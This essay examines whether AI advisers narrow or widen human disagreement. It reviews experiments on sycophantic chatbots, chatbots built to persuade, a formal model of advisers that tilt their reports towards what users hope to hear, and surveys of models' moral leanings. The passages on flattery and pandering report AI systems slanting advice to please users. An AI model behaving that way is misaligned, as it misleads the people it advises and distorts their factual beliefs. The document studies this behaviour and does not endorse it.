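Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, directly tested whether flattering chatbots push people's decisions further apart. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others involved a moral choice, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser when the winner might just have been lucky.

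Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking for a few minutes to a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. About 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning, and it agreed with users more than it disagreed in each of the 30 tasks.

Even so, the conversations brought people's choices closer together. Among people who decided alone, those who had leaned towards a higher number and those who had leaned lower ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. A conversation with the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The effect did not differ significantly for moral decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

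Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped by telling people things they had overlooked. Someone who leans towards giving the stranger nothing has probably already thought of the reasons for keeping the money. If 62% of what the chatbot mentions supports that choice, the other 38% may still include something new, such as the fact that the stranger will probably receive double the amount sent. Consistent with this, people who used the chatbot made smaller errors on the questions with correct answers. Decisions on which people spent longer didn't converge more, so extra thinking time probably wasn't the cause.

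In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the chatbot to help users feel confident in their leanings. The share of considerations supporting those leanings rose to 77%, and most of the convergence disappeared. So flattery reduces agreement, but the ordinary chatbot supplied enough information to outweigh that effect.

These results don't contradict those of Hewitt and colleagues. Few people have a settled opinion about how to divide a stranger's prize, and someone who has just read the rules of a game may have missed something important. People who have argued about taxes for years have probably heard most of the considerations on both sides, so a chatbot has less to tell them, and they may have more reason to resist persuasion.

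The considerations in Conlon and Schwardmann's study also aren't all facts. A chatbot might mention that the stranger will probably receive double, which corrects or completes someone's factual beliefs, or it might say that generosity is admirable, which appeals to their values. Either could change the amount they send, so convergence on the moral decisions doesn't show how much of the disagreement was factual. The newest model in these experiments was GPT-5.2, and a more capable one might be better at both informing people and appealing to their values.

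### Chatbots with instructions to change minds

Some researchers have built chatbots to bring people's opinions closer together. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how much support their country should give Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). Walter excluded people who chose the middle option, which was to keep support at its current level, and told a GPT-4o chatbot to persuade some of the others to move towards it. The control group discussed Ukraine with another chatbot, which validated their opinions.

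The persuasive chatbot reduced the average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points relative to the control group, and the effect was still significant about a month later. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, but didn't change in the control group. Most participants kept their original answer, so the average change came from larger shifts by a minority.

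This result is better than that of the chatbots in the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, but Walter's chatbot had an advantage. It was given two sets of fact-checked arguments, one for moving liberals to the centre and one for moving conservatives there, along with each participant's political side. It could therefore give liberals and conservatives different arguments. Both sides could move towards the middle without coming to share any new belief, and they might move apart again if they compared what they had been told.

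Walter's second experiment, on immigration, partly answers this objection. Some participants talked to a chatbot, and some talked to a human opponent who would earn $1 for changing the participant's mind. Others read the list of arguments given to the human persuaders, which covered both sides. These readers moved significantly towards the middle, about as much as people who had talked to the chatbot. This suggests that people on opposite sides can move closer together after reading the same material, without a conversation.

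However, the second experiment had no control group, because everyone in it received some form of persuasion. Walter had excluded people who started in the middle, so careless or random answers would also tend to move the average toward the middle when people answered again. The first experiment had a control group that allows for this.

Participants who said they had learned something new, and those who trusted the source, tended to change their opinions more. Enjoying the conversation made no difference once Walter took learning and trust into account. This fits the idea that information changed their minds, though people who changed their minds may also be more inclined to say they learned something.

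Other experiments show that the form of the conversation matters. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026), Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues had 527 Americans argue either for or against their own view of a political issue. Most argued with a chatbot, while a small group wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view against a chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay. The chatbot had no such advantage when people argued against their own view. One explanation is that the chatbot changed minds by supplying opposing arguments, which people arguing against their own view had to produce themselves.

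*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tried to make 1,968 people either more or less confident in their political opinions, or talked to them about something else. It made people less confident, for up to 21 days, but failed to make them more confident. People who are less sure of their opinions may find it easier to compromise. But A and B could both lose confidence in their views about the drug-use site and still vote on opposite sides.

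### Changing the moral verdict itself

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to change moral judgements directly. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Participants also discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

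Both kinds of persuasion seemed to work. Among the 26 people whose ratings were low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other acts didn't change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

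The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so these results could also have arisen because extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The comparison with the other acts doesn't rule it out by itself, because people's average rating of those acts was already near the middle.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot changed people's values. A one-sentence story leaves out many details. If the chatbot suggested that the relative had been ill and was likely to improve, a participant might judge the manager less harshly while disapproving of favouritism as much as before. The participant's view of the facts would have changed because they accepted something the chatbot had made up.

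The conversations affected participants' ratings much more consistently than how severely they wanted to punish the people in the stories. People may therefore stay in conflict even after their ratings change. Two managers whose ratings of favouritism move from 3 and 8 to 5 and 7 may still have the same argument about whether to fire someone for it.

One way to tell information from persuasion is to change the chatbot's instructions but not the facts. An honest adviser reports the same number of lives saved whatever its maker wants people to think of the drug-use site, so its effect on their verdicts should depend on the facts, not the instructions. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the direction in which opinion moved depended on the chatbot's instructions. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, six models without such instructions moved opinion in roughly the same direction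 as expert briefings and discussion had, which looks more like the effect of information.

An adviser can also persuade people using only true statements. Suppose it truthfully tells A, who supports the site, about the needles in the park, and B, who opposes it, about the overdoses staff have treated. Both may become more moderate, but neither has heard all the relevant facts, and their new agreement depends on what the adviser left out.

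### An adviser that also tries to please

Commercial advisers have a reason to slant their advice even without instructions to persuade anyone, because people may prefer an adviser that gives them good news. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI adviser that knows more than its user about some fact and aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. The second aim gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what each user would like to believe.

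A much simpler version than theirs shows how this can keep people apart. Let T be the true number of lives that the drug-use site saves each year, W the number that the user hopes to hear, and s the weight that the adviser puts on pleasing the user. The adviser reports

(1 − s) × T + s × W.

Suppose T is 6, A hopes to hear 10 and B hopes to hear 0. Honest advisers would report 6 to both. Since A sets the badness of condoning drug use at 1 and B at 5, their scores would be +5 and +1, and both would approve of the site. If s is 0.3, A hears 7.2 and B hears 4.2. A's score is then +6.2 and B's is −0.8, so they still disagree about a site that both would support if they knew the truth.

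If A and B both believe what they hear, their beliefs end up s × (W_A − W_B) apart, which here is 3. The same amount of flattery can bring people closer together if they start out badly mistaken, or push them apart if they already roughly agree. If A believed 10 and B believed 2, even these flattering advisers have reduced the gap from 8 to 3. But if they believed 6.5 and 5.5, the advisers have increased it from 1 to 3 and created a conflict.

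In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who underestimate the adviser's incentive to flatter them mistake flattery for information. Their political preferences then distort their factual beliefs, and people with different preferences become more polarised. Users who understand the incentive can correct for the bias they expect, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the flattering adviser's reports respond less to the truth. In the simple version of the model, each extra life saved raises the reported figure by only 0.7.

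The model also implies that flattery does the most damage when people's hopes and beliefs conflict. Suppose B hopes that the site is useless. A flattering report doesn't change much if B already believes that, but if B suspects that the site works, the report could lead B to give up a correct belief. Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed users receive more informative and less slanted advice, so the people who most need advice may get the worst advice.

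There is some evidence that real chatbots slant their answers in this way. *AI Pandering* reports that chatbots adapt to the user's politics early in a conversation, most strongly for personas with extreme views. But companies may have less to gain from this than expected. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, they found no clear trend towards more flattery over time.

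Egorov and Sonin also show that one can measure how closely an adviser follows the truth without knowing it, by varying what users say they want and believe. In the simple version, A could ask about the site while claiming to hope for 10, then ask again in a new conversation while claiming to hope for 0. The answers would be 7.2 and 4.2. The truth is the same in both conversations, so the difference of 3 comes entirely from the 10-point change in A's stated hopes, and s must be 0.3. A can then divide 4.2 by 0.7 to get the true figure, 6. If B does the same, they will both approve of the site.

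## Whether the AI advisers would agree with one another

Advisers that never flatter anyone could still disagree. Suppose A's adviser estimates that the drug-use site saves 8 lives a year and B's adviser estimates 3. A scores the site at +7 and B scores it at −2, so they disagree, although both would have approved of it if both advisers had estimated 8. Advisers can settle the factual part of a dispute only if they agree on the facts, and even then they might recommend different things.

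### When two honest advisers must agree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people cannot disagree about the probability of an event if they have the same priors and their posteriors for the event are common knowledge. A prior is the probability a person gives to something before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The theorem assumes that both people revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so.

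Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else does. It becomes common knowledge when one of them says it aloud.

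Bonanno and Nehring's survey *Agreeing to Disagree* (1997), which has the same title as Aumann's paper, shows how two people can reach agreement just by telling each other their probabilities. In their example, two scientists think that one of seven laws of nature is true, and they agree on how likely each one is. They want to know whether a proposition is true, which it is under four of the laws. Each scientist runs a different experiment, and both know which result each law would produce.

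| Law | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior chance, out of 32 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Does the proposition hold? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Result of the first experiment | a | a | a | b | b | b | c |
| Result of the second experiment | y | y | x | y | x | x | x |

Before the experiments, both scientists give the proposition a probability of 24/32, or 75%. Suppose law 6 is true. The first scientist gets result b, which leaves laws 4, 5 and 6 possible and raises the probability to 12/14, or 86%. The second gets result x, which leaves laws 3, 5, 6 and 7 possible and lowers the probability to 15/21, or 71%.

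They then tell each other only these probabilities. Under law 7 the first scientist would have announced zero, so the second rules out law 7 and moves to 15/17, or 88%. Under law 4 the second scientist would have announced 9/11, so the first rules out law 4 and moves to 7/9, or 78%. They then announce their new probabilities. Under law 3 the first scientist would now be certain that the proposition holds, so the second rules out law 3 and also moves to 78%.

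The scientists now agree on a probability above the 75% they started with, even though law 6 makes the proposition false. Perfectly rational advisers can therefore agree on a probability further from the truth than their initial one if the evidence is misleading.

AI advisers can also agree while missing something that their combined evidence would show. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a commentary on a 1982 paper by the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis, describes two people who each roll a fair die in private. Both put the chance that their numbers match at one in six, and each knows that the other does too. If both have rolled a six, they will keep agreeing on one in six until one of them reveals their roll. AI advisers should therefore exchange their evidence as well as their conclusions.

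The amount of communication needn't be an obstacle to agreement. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites computer scientist Scott Aaronson's result that two parties with common priors need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, however complicated the subject is. Agreeing within 10 percentage points nine times out of ten would take on the order of 1,000 messages, which two AI systems could exchange quickly.

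### Different starting points

Two advisers with different priors can see the same evidence, make no mistakes and still disagree. Suppose one starts with a 50% probability that the site saves more than 5 lives a year and the other starts with 10%. They read a study whose results are four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first moves to 80% and the second to about 31%. Even if each knows exactly what the other thinks and why, neither has to revise its estimate further.

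More evidence would bring the advisers closer to agreement. If the evidence were 1,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, one adviser would end up 99.9% confident in the claim and the other 99.1%. Different priors therefore matter most when there is little evidence, as is often the case with a new policy.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* argues that we can't expect an AI system to share priors with every person it deals with. Two AI systems may have more similar priors, since developers train them on much of the same text, but those priors won't necessarily be identical. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, describes an argument by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that people shouldn't just adopt different priors, because a rational person's prior should allow for the possibility of having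 been the other person. This argument seems even more persuasive for AI advisers. If an adviser's prior comes from one company's training choices, there is no obvious reason to think it better than a prior that comes from another company's.

Advisers can also disagree because they haven't compared estimates. In an example of Aaronson's, a stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. One person learns that the stranger is a woman, and another learns that the stranger is old. The first puts the probability that the stranger is a woman at 100%, and the second puts it at 50%. They would agree as soon as they shared these estimates. But advisers that work for opposing principals may never share theirs, and if one has reason to suspect that the other slants its reports to please its principal, it can't treat those reports as sincere estimates.

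Aaronson also writes that in a rational disagreement, under the theorem's assumptions, you shouldn't be able to predict whether the other person's next estimate will be higher or lower than yours, because you should already have allowed for anything you could predict. If A's adviser keeps giving the higher estimate after many exchanges with B's, at least one of the theorem's assumptions doesn't hold for them.

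### Why the theorem doesn't extend to ends

The exchange of probabilities works because each announcement is evidence about the same fact. Hearing "86%" gives the second scientist evidence about which law is true. But if A learns that B sets the badness of condoning drug use at 5, A learns about B's preference and gets no reason to change their own.

Bonanno and Nehring describe an extension of the theorem from probabilities to actions. In a story they retell, two detectives from the same police school investigate a murder separately and exchange no clues. If it becomes common knowledge whom each plans to arrest, they must be planning to arrest the same person. This holds only because the school taught both of them the same procedure for turning information into a decision. Suppose instead that they went to different schools, and the first detective was taught to make an arrest at a probability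 of 70% and the second at 90%. If they agree that the butler is 78% likely to be guilty, the first will arrest him and the second will not, and further discussion of his guilt need not change that.

A moral realist could object that values are beliefs too. If there is a truth about how bad it is to condone drug use, A and B could treat each other's moral opinions as evidence of it, and the theorem would apply if they also started with the same priors about morality. But people with very different moral outlooks seem unlikely to share those priors.

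### What AI can settle in late 2026

AI advisers are most likely to agree about mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Even if two advisers started with opposite hunches about a conjecture, a valid proof would settle it for both.

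Judgements about which research is worth doing have no such check. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose one proposal from each of 92 pairs on AI safety. The best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so 60% is only modest evidence of skill. In a rerun that Sarah Wang described in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The models may sometimes have been right where the experts were wrong, but nobody can find out without doing the research.

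Forecasts of what a policy will do fall somewhere between these cases. Reality eventually provides some feedback, but it can be slow and ambiguous. Suppose that a city has about 40 overdose deaths a year, which vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6. To tell whether the site saves 8 lives a year or 3, an adviser has to detect a difference of 5. If it compares average deaths over n years before the site opened with n years after, the standard error is

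√(2 × 40 / n), or about 8.9/√n.

A difference of 5 reaches twice the standard error only when n is about 13, so the adviser would need about 13 years of figures before the opening and 13 after, even if nothing else about the city changed. A more capable adviser can't extract information that one city's death counts don't contain. It could pool figures from many cities, but it would have to judge how similar those cities are, and two advisers could disagree about that.

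An adviser might therefore reasonably tell A and B that either figure is possible. If A and B accept the same probabilities and care only about the average, they can use the expected number of lives instead of the true number. But they would only have agreed on an estimate, so later evidence could reopen the dispute, as it could for unresolved forecasts about AI.

### An adviser that starts from the user's principles

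Advisers that agreed on every fact could still give opposite advice, and in one well-known proposal they would do so by design. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, describe software that takes a person's moral principles, gathers the relevant information and recommends the option that best fits those principles. If someone wants to protect the environment, it identifies the bin that will get their paper cup recycled. It could also rank the alternatives, or work out a person's principles by asking what they think about various cases.

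The proposal adapts an idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who analysed moral statements by how an "ideal observer" would react. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can take in all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the last three qualities but let the user decide what counts as moral. The software's advice therefore always takes the form "if *these* are your principles", then you ought to do this.

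Suppose the advisers have established that the site saves 3 lives a year. A's adviser recommends supporting it and B's recommends opposing it, and each has correctly worked out what follows from its user's values. B's adviser could agree that someone with A's values should support the site, so the advisers don't contradict each other, but the conflict between A and B remains.

These advisers might not give their users the same facts, either. Giubilini and Savulescu write that advisers would gather different types of information for people with different values. A strict utilitarian's adviser would look only at expected benefits and harms, while a religious person's might also look at whether an act breaks a commandment. A might hear mostly about overdoses and B mostly about public attitudes to drugs. Even if everything they heard was true, they wouldn't share all the relevant facts unless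 their advisers also supplied what the other side considered important.

Giubilini and Savulescu do not want the software to serve every principle, so they suggest that a panel of moral experts build in some basic limits, such as a ban on advice about killing or stealing. These limits would stop it from helping a murderer, but they would cause a problem in the disputes where people most need advice. Many opponents of abortion consider it killing, and an execution certainly is. The experts would have to bar the software from advising on these subjects or decide which side's view to build in.

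### Objections to the proposal

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) object that such an adviser helps only people who already have the right values, because it never pushes anyone to question the values they entered. They also worry that people will stop exercising their moral judgement, much as drivers who rely on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. If the software then broke down, its users would be no better at moral reasoning than before, and possibly worse.

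Giubilini and Savulescu expect the software to give surprising advice at times, which should make people reconsider. Someone who enters utilitarian principles might learn that they ought to give away most of their income. That person could then give more than they had planned, or conclude that they aren't a utilitarian after all. Giubilini and Savulescu reject moral relativism and hope this process would eventually lead people towards more objective moral codes. Landes and colleagues are less optimistic, because people tend to think their own moral values are better than other people's and are reluctant to change them.

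Landes and colleagues prefer an adviser that asks questions, such as why someone might choose a vegan pizza over a steak. They compare this to pointing out of the window so a friend can see the rain, instead of telling the friend it is raining. Such an adviser might change the value part of a disagreement, whereas one that takes values as given would not. But it could widen the disagreement as easily as narrow it. For example, B might think harder about drug use and then set its badness at 7.

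In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that artificial moral advisers address problems inside one person's reasoning, such as inconsistency or failing to act on one's own values. The most divisive disputes are between value systems that are each coherent, so making both sides more consistent won't resolve them. Their prototype, CONSIDER, presents the user with a serious case for the opposing view. It is meant to help people understand what they value and why, and they don't count it as a failure if nobody changes their mind.

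### How language models judge moral cases

All of this assumes that an adviser has no moral leanings, or can set them aside. Current language models do have moral leanings, which vary by company.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. In one, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated how wrong each act was, from 0 to 4.

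The models ranked the scenarios in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. They differed from people most over loyalty. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another, and OpenAI's formed a particularly distinct group.

Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average, generally in the same direction, towards less concern for loyalty and authority. Kirgis also concludes that models differ more from one another as they become more capable, although the results mostly measure how far the models are from people.

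Ratings of wrongness don't show what a model would recommend, but *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models for decisions. The models answered 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, often saving some people but killing others. The dilemmas came from an online game that had recorded millions of players' choices. Each model answered every dilemma ten times, once with no moral guidance and nine times with instructions to follow a particular outlook, such as utilitarianism or loyalty to family.

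Without guidance, all the models gave the same answer to 11 of the 27 dilemmas. Sometimes they agreed with one another but not with people. Every model chose to pull the lever when that meant sacrificing oneself to save five others, while only 38% of players did. This may be because the models answered based on what a person ought to do, while the players answered based on what they would do. Even the models closest to the players chose the players' majority answer only 59% of the time. Letting Alibaba's Qwen model reason at length before answering made it pull the lever more often but didn't bring its answers closer to the players'.

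Telling the models which moral principles to follow changed their answers considerably. On average, they pulled the lever 82% of the time when told to follow utilitarianism and 31% of the time when told to put family first. Asked whether to save a best friend at the cost of five strangers, they chose the friend 81% of the time under family loyalty and 13% under fairness. An adviser that took its principles from the user would likewise give different answers to the same facts. But the models didn't always follow the principles well. When told to follow duty-based ethics, they gave explanations that contradicted their answers 14% of the time.

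Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested models on 1,618 real dilemmas, rather than artificial ones like trolley problems. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of the model's answers that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of people's judgements that did. For the best models, the two shares differed by 25 percentage points on average. Where people were almost evenly divided, the difference was about 34 points, because the models tended to give one answer nearly every time, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

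Combining the answers of all ten models reduced the average gap only to 22 points. If different models had taken different sides, as people do, combining their answers should have reduced the gap much more. The models also drew on a narrower range of values. Their ten most common values made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people.

If many people took their moral advice from these models, they might agree more often. The models' shared leaning would produce this agreement without anyone learning a new fact. Someone in an evenly divided dispute could easily take an adviser's confidence as a sign that the question was settled.

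These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, which are much less capable than those in use at the end of 2026. Newer models may lean differently, but nothing in the results suggests that greater capability alone would make them agree with people.

### Why the models differ

Models from the same company cluster together, which suggests that training choices matter. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers, and companies do this differently. Kirgis thinks these differences are a plausible cause of the clustering but can't confirm it, because the study only compared finished models. For example, loyalty often conflicts with honesty, so if developers reward honesty, a model may come to treat disloyalty as less serious without anyone intending it.

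Ding and colleagues found that prompts affect the answers. But prompts can't fully explain the differences between companies' models, because Kirgis gave every model the same instructions. At most, the models may have reacted differently to the same wording.

The models may also have filled in missing details differently, as people can when they read one-sentence stories. A model that assumes the employee's joke gave the competitors useful information has a reason to judge him more harshly, even if it values loyalty no more than another model does. None of the three studies checked for this. Researchers could ask each model what it had assumed, add those details to the story and then ask for its verdict again. Any disagreement that disappeared would have come from different assumptions about the facts.

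Leanings of this kind would matter less if users gave their advisers precise principles, but hardly anyone has them. Suppose B tells the adviser only that condoning drug use is "very wrong". One company's model treats this as equivalent to losing 5 lives and another's as equivalent to losing 2. If the site saves 3 lives a year, the first model scores it at −2 for B and the second at +1. B would then oppose or support the site depending on which company's model B used. To avoid this, the adviser could ask B how many lives the site would have to save before B accepted it.

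## Philosophers and the use of the far future

Philosophers come closer than most people to having precise principles they could give an AI adviser. They have spent years examining their moral views, they know the opposing arguments, and they can read the same studies as everyone else. If information and reflection were enough to end moral disagreement, philosophers should rarely disagree about morality.

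### What philosophers believe

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the results of the PhilPapers Survey, which they ran in autumn 2020. They invited 7,685 academic philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could endorse more than one answer to a question, so some of these rows add up to more than 100%.

| Question | Answers that philosophers accepted or leaned towards |
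|---|---|
| What makes acts right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% |
| What makes a life go well? | Objective list 53%, getting what one wants 19%, pleasure 13%, other 20% |
| May we eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only animal products 27%, neither 18%, other 10% |
| Is abortion permissible in the first three months? | Yes 82%, no 13%, other 5% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18%, other 7% |

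Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes. Deontologists think some duties hold even when breaking them would produce a better outcome, and virtue ethicists start from what a good person would do. An "objective list" contains things, such as knowledge and friendship, that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

Philosophers divide almost evenly over what makes acts right, but they agree much more about abortion and capital punishment. People with different theories can favour the same action, as the philosophers who wrote about climate policy did, so the first row overstates how much they conflict. But philosophers may agree about abortion because similar people go into philosophy. Two-thirds of them are atheists, and they prefer socialism to capitalism by 53% to 30%.

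The survey included no question about population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A planning document, *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), lists one relevant question that the organisers considered and dropped. It was about the non-identity problem, which is whether an act can wrong someone who would never have existed without it.

Bourget and Chalmers had run a smaller survey in 2009, which asked about moral theories but not about abortion or eating animals. In comparable departments, the share of philosophers who chose only deontology fell from 25.9% to 22.5%, the share who chose only consequentialism fell from 23.6% to 21.3%, and the share who chose only virtue ethics stayed at 18.2%. Some of the decline probably comes from a new form that made it easier to endorse several answers. In both years, two philosophers picked at random from those who chose exactly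 one of the three theories had a 34% chance of agreeing, compared with 33% for an even three-way split.

Philosophers who took both surveys didn't move towards agreement either, and one of the clearer majorities in moral philosophy shrank slightly. In 2009, 75% of them would have diverted a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, and 6% would not. By 2020, after eleven more years to reflect, the figures were 67% and 11%.

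### What the survey leaves open

Survey organisers have little reason to ask whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, because everyone would give the same answer. Bourget and Chalmers wanted questions that would suit a multiple-choice format and be familiar to at least half of the philosophers they invited, and such questions are often well known because people dispute them. *Where the Light Is Better*, an essay about the survey in The Point, opens with the old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Anyone who uses the survey results to estimate what share of all moral questions divides philosophers makes a similar mistake.

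Philosophers also disagree about some of the relevant facts. Most accept that some fish are conscious (65% accept, 15% reject), but they divide over flies (35% accept, 38% reject) and lean against worms (24% accept, 47% reject). Someone who thinks that fish feel nothing has less reason to object to fishing. But disagreement about consciousness explains only part of the disagreement about meat, because 89% of philosophers accept that cats are conscious, and they presumably think the same of pigs. Even if all the others approved of eating meat, about three-quarters of the philosophers who approve of it would still think that mammals are conscious. Those philosophers could disagree with vegetarians about some other fact, such as whether one customer's choices affect how many animals farmers raise.

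Disagreement over abortion depends heavily on religion. The correlation between believing in God and thinking abortion permissible is −0.65, so belief in God statistically accounts for about 42% of the variation in views on abortion. Philosophers have heard the main arguments for and against God's existence and still disagree. Whether God exists, like whether a fetus has a soul, is arguably a factual question whose answer no adviser could check.

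Some of the remaining disagreement comes from poor reasoning. The survey also asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. Among philosophers who wouldn't push him, 33% also refused to divert the trolley in the other case if they had read about the footbridge first, but only 16% if they read about it afterwards. The order of the questions is no reason to answer either one differently. Bourget and Chalmers checked every pair of questions and found hardly any other effects this strong, so most answers are probably more stable.

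### Whether ideal reasoners would agree

Philosophers' disagreements might still disappear if everyone had full information and reasoned perfectly. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we assume they would when we talk about moral reasons. On his account, you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. That version has no false beliefs, knows everything relevant, and has made its desires as coherent as possible. Smith thought that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, and that if they wouldn't, there would be no moral reasons of this kind. He drew hope from disputes that argument had already helped to settle, such as the one over slavery.

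Derek Parfit made a similar claim in *On What Matters* (2011). He expected people to reach similar views about what matters if they knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and consequentialism support the same principles. If Parfit is right, the even split in the PhilPapers Survey is due more to unfinished philosophical work than to opposed values.

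But moral views can also converge for reasons unrelated to good arguments. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill note that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. They also cite the Mormon Church, which was under pressure from the US government to give up polygamy and did so in 1890, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. These cases make past agreement weaker evidence of what ideal reasoners would think, though argument may have played a part in them too.

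Sharon Street denies that full information and perfect reasoning would be enough to end moral disagreement. She imagines an "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants above all to torture people, knows every relevant fact and never contradicts himself. In her view, people's reasons for action follow from the values they start with, so Caligula makes no mistake. She also argues that evolution shaped our starting values, and that they would have been very different if we had evolved to live like social insects.

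Smith can reply that a Caligula with full information and perfect coherence would lose his taste for torture, but it is hard to say why he would. Street's example is therefore a good reason to doubt that every possible reasoner would converge. It is weaker evidence about ordinary well-meaning people, whose values start much closer together. Even the Hopi and the white Americans whom Brandt compared had far more in common with each other than with Caligula.

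In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith raised a problem that affects ordinary people too. To find out what you would value after ideal reflection, someone has to decide how long the reflection lasts, which arguments you hear first, and how much it may change your mind or personality. Different choices could lead to different values, and if there is no moral truth to aim for, you can only choose between processes using your present preferences. You might also dislike the result. Carlsmith imagines a vastly enhanced version of himself, "Galaxy Joe", whose advice might strike him as alien.

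The two trolley questions are a small, real example of this. If their order can change what a trained philosopher says, an AI adviser could influence what its principal comes to value by choosing which arguments to present first, even if it presents them all fairly.

### Acting only where informed wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI system that doesn't depend on everyone coming to agree. He introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

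The AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. Only the first of these conditions is about settling facts. The others could also change people's values, so they go well beyond the role of an AI adviser that leaves the choice of goals to whoever it advises.

Yudkowsky describes three difficulties in predicting what someone would want. The prediction may be uncertain, which he calls "spread". The person's wishes may contradict one another, which he calls "muddle", as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if they weren't. And the predicted wish may be so far from the person's present views that they couldn't understand it, which he calls "distance".

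The system would act only where many people's predicted wishes strongly agree. It would consider how firm and clear those wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a firm wish shared by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled preference shared by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

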